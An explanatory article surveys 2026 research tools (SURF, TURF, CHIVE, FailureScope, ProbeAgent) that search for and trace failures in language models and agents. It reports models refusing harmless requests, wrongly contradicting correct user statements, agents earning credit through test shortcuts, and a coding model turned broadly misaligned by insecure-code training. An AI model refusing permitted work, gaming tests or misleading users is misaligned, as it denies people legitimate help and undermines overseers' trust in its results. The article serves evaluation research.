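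To find such failures, the researchers built SURF, which searches over combinations of attributes like those that Rahn and colleagues used. A tester writes a rubric for a behaviour used in the wrong place, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF then repeats four steps:

1. It draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts to fit them.
2. The target answers, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
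3. SURF adds the results to a stored list and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.
4. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the stored prompts that used it, and draws the next attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose the list holds three prompts. One combines formal wording with translation and scores 90, another combines formal wording with a deadline and scores 80, and the third combines translation with a deadline and scores 30. Formal wording then has a weight of 170, translation 120 and a deadline 110. SURF will therefore choose formal wording for 42.5% of its next draws, although there is no direct evidence that formal wording caused the high scores.

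An attribute that appears in none of the stored prompts has a weight of zero, so SURF can't return to it. Nearly all the exploration happens in the first round, when every attribute is equally likely, and the later rounds exploit what that round found. Running about 15 searches in parallel, as Rahn and colleagues did, makes up for this.

They tried SURF on six commercial models current in late 2025 and on Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has released its training data. The table shows the share of each search's 75 final prompts that produced a violation.

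| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
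| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

The searches found almost every kind of failure in every model. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function for a web shop, apparently because the request contained words like "voucher" and "invoice". GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a computer program. Opus 4.5 treated a message about a locked-in child as a riddle. Unneeded mathematics, a fifth category of failure, was much rarer.

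The percentages describe the best prompts each search found, so they don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests in general. Tülu 3 did worst in three of the four columns, but the attributes came from its training prompts, which may have given the search an advantage.

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. The researchers then tried dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?" Murray and colleagues describe the failure as very robust, and it does survive many rewordings, but putting brackets around 2+5 can remove it. SURF's other prompts showed a small average drop when reworded, but some of their wordings could likewise always fail and others never fail.

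### Tracing failures to the training data

Nobody outside Anthropic can search Haiku's training data to find out why it rejects correct sums. For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, which searches the training data for the source of a failure. A language model first lists ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. Given a failure, TURF identifies which attribute of the response violates the rules and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts the attributes that the corresponding prompts share. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count.

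Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. Highly formal vocabulary appeared with 831 of the 1,000 matching response attributes. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate elaborate language with requests for code.

A high count is only a clue, since a feature that is common throughout the data would score highly for many behaviours. Changing the data and retraining the model is a better test. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 prompts that credit an invention to the wrong person, with responses that correct the mistake. The trained model also rejected true statements in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed some of these examples, or added examples of true statements with correct answers,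 the model rejected true statements less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

In a harmless quirk, Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with a phrase expressing hope that they were correct. Over 100,000 training examples combine such a problem with this phrase. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it.

Such habits can also distort benchmark scores. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often combines LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with solutions that call a Python library. The model can't run that library, but it can write a call to it and make up the result. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model called the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The habit had persisted even though the model's later reinforcement learning on mathematics rewarded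 correct answers.

Learning of this kind is hard to avoid because training examples don't come labeled with which features matter. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that training updates can't separate the part of the data that teaches the task from whatever accompanies it, and proposes a way to separate them. For a coding model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, the method removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the improvement at the task.

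### Testing causes without the training data

Testers who can't see a model's training data can still find out which part of a prompt sets off a failure by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates this. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chat logs, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

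In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short random-number function would return in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The names suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. In another case, a light comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted". It stayed a comedy when "love" replaced "hooked on".

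These experiments give good evidence about triggers, but they don't explain why the model learned to respond to them. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the investigator's written explanations probably contain errors or omit important influences, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another model predict those effects, and none did. The tools' output usually mentioned both the trigger and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

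A case from another model may help explain DeepSeek's Russian answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had answered an English prompt in Russian. According to Karvonen and colleagues' summary, the cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in their original language. DeepSeek's data may contain the same mistake, but outsiders can't check without access to it. Most of the behaviours in the WeirdChat catalogue have no similar clue to their cause.

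### Do models share weaknesses?

If accidents in the training data cause many failures, models trained on similar data should share weaknesses, and other models should have different ones. Some failures seem specific to one family. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of a difficult conversation, while Kane and colleagues note that Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B don't. But SURF got five of the seven models it was tested on to refuse harmless requests nearly every time. All developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they may well be making similar mistakes when they do.

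*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks according to which models fail them. If two models fail both a history question and a coding exercise, and two other models pass both, it would tend to put the two tasks in the same group despite their different subjects. Saban applied this method to 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and obtained 25 groups. About 87% of the groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

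Saban tested whether the groups could help predict a new model's failures by leaving out one model at a time, rebuilding the groups from the others, and predicting which groups the missing model would mostly fail. Copying the results of the most similar remaining model gave an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a group the missing model mostly failed had an 88% chance of ranking above one it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote among the other models gave an AUC of 0.74.

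That is good evidence of shared weaknesses only if the underlying failures are real, and many of them look doubtful. The paper reports that all four leading models failed the same 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the same 453 of 500 from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Models as capable as GPT-5.4 normally get most tasks in both benchmarks right. A fault in how the tests were run or scored seems more likely than a shared weakness, and these two benchmarks supply 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed. Such a fault would also produce the groups mixing general knowledge with coding that the paper presents as a discovery.

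Saban also tested five models on 363 conversations of different lengths. All five failed the largest group, which held 162 conversations, mostly the longest. In a group of ten, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded where the GPT and Claude models nearly always failed, but Saban rightly treats this difference as a hypothesis to test because the group is so small. Only GPT-5.4 failed another 21, probably because of a fault in the test software, according to the paper. A third data set, of attacks on AI agents, contained an apparent weakness that was entirely the judge's error. The judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs when no agent had executed the harmful command, which shows that a faulty test can make several models appear to share a weakness.

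### Failures that agents repeat

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as ProbeLLM, takes more care to rule out faulty tests. It looks for failures in agents, which combine a language model with a harness, the software that manages the model's tools and context. The researchers built 347 new test environments from 14 benchmark tasks. A test counts only if a reference solution passes it, an agent that does nothing fails it, and a separate reviewer finds no flaw in it. The reviewer rejected 638 drafts that had passed the first two checks, most often because an agent could get credit through a shortcut.

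Across 22 combinations of model and harness, the researchers collected 1,244 failures, each with a proposed explanation. They grouped the failures by cause and wrote 536 descriptions of failure modes, which are more specific than the usual error categories. Incomplete work, for example, has separate descriptions for agents that keep planning an action without taking it and agents that keep researching without ever writing the file. Two people checked 30 failures and accepted the assigned description 90% of the time. They also correctly rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups.

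ProbeAgent can also test whether an explanation of a failure is right. Suppose an agent computes a total but never saves the required report. ProbeAgent builds *sibling tasks*, which still require a saved result but use different data, tools or file formats, and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. The researchers tested 94 explanations on at least three sibling tasks each. The mistake never recurred in 48 cases, recurred in fewer than two thirds of the tasks in 26, and recurred in two thirds or more in only 20. A plausible explanation of a single failure evidently predicts the agent's later behavior poorly, at least when a language model writes it.

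Only 27 of the 565 groups contained failures from more than one combination of model and harness. That number depends on how finely the software divides the failures, so it is not firm evidence that agents have little in common. The groups average just over two failures each. With a slightly stricter setting, the number of shared groups drops to 13. In a test on 961 of the failures, removing the rule that keeps groups tight put 650 of them in one group, but the descriptions then fitted new failures less well.

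Comparing pairs of agents under the same setting is more informative. Huang and colleagues picked out nine related pairs, which differed only in model version or only in harness. Four of the nine (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%). We would expect this if related models inherit weaknesses from similar training, but nine pairs are very few. Six of them also pair Claude Sonnet 5 with itself in different harnesses, so those six are not independent of each other.

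### Rates in use and rankings

Ranking models by how many failures a search finds in them can badly misrank them, as ProbeAgent's results show. Its search found 87 failures in 52 groups for Kimi K3, more groups than for most of the other agents. But when the researchers ran agents on the same fixed set of tasks, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, 94%. The search counts depend on where each search happened to go and how long it continued. The failure rates also have limits, since they come from only 18 trials per agent, on tasks chosen because they separated the agents well. Petri's comparisons, which give every model the same seeds, are fairer but still depend on the choice of seeds.

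The catalogues are also a poor guide to how often users meet these failures. WeirdChat's rates apply to prompts that a search selected because they produced failures, and nobody has measured how often people send similar prompts. Many real conversations also include material that the searches left out, such as system prompts and earlier exchanges. When Murray and colleagues put Anthropic's published system prompts in front of SURF's prompts, the Claude models failed much less often. Almost any earlier exchange in the conversation made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true statements about inventors, even one that showed the same kind of rejection.

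The failures a search finds may also differ in kind from those that occur unprovoked. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sampled a billion responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to see what rare outputs such as profanity look like when nothing encourages them. It then tested whether methods that make such outputs more common produce typical examples. Special instructions required little computing, but their examples remained far from typical no matter how much computing the researchers used. Training the model on genuine examples produced more typical outputs, but only after about a million runs of the model, most of them to find the training examples. WeirdChat avoids part of this problem because its rates come from sampling the unmodified models, though its prompts still come from a search.

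OpenAI describes using AI models to review millions of real conversations for misaligned behaviour. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. This kind of review can measure how common a failure is, which no search can do alone, but only after users have encountered it. A worsening mood is also a poor signal for failures that please the user, such as flattery or a confident false answer.
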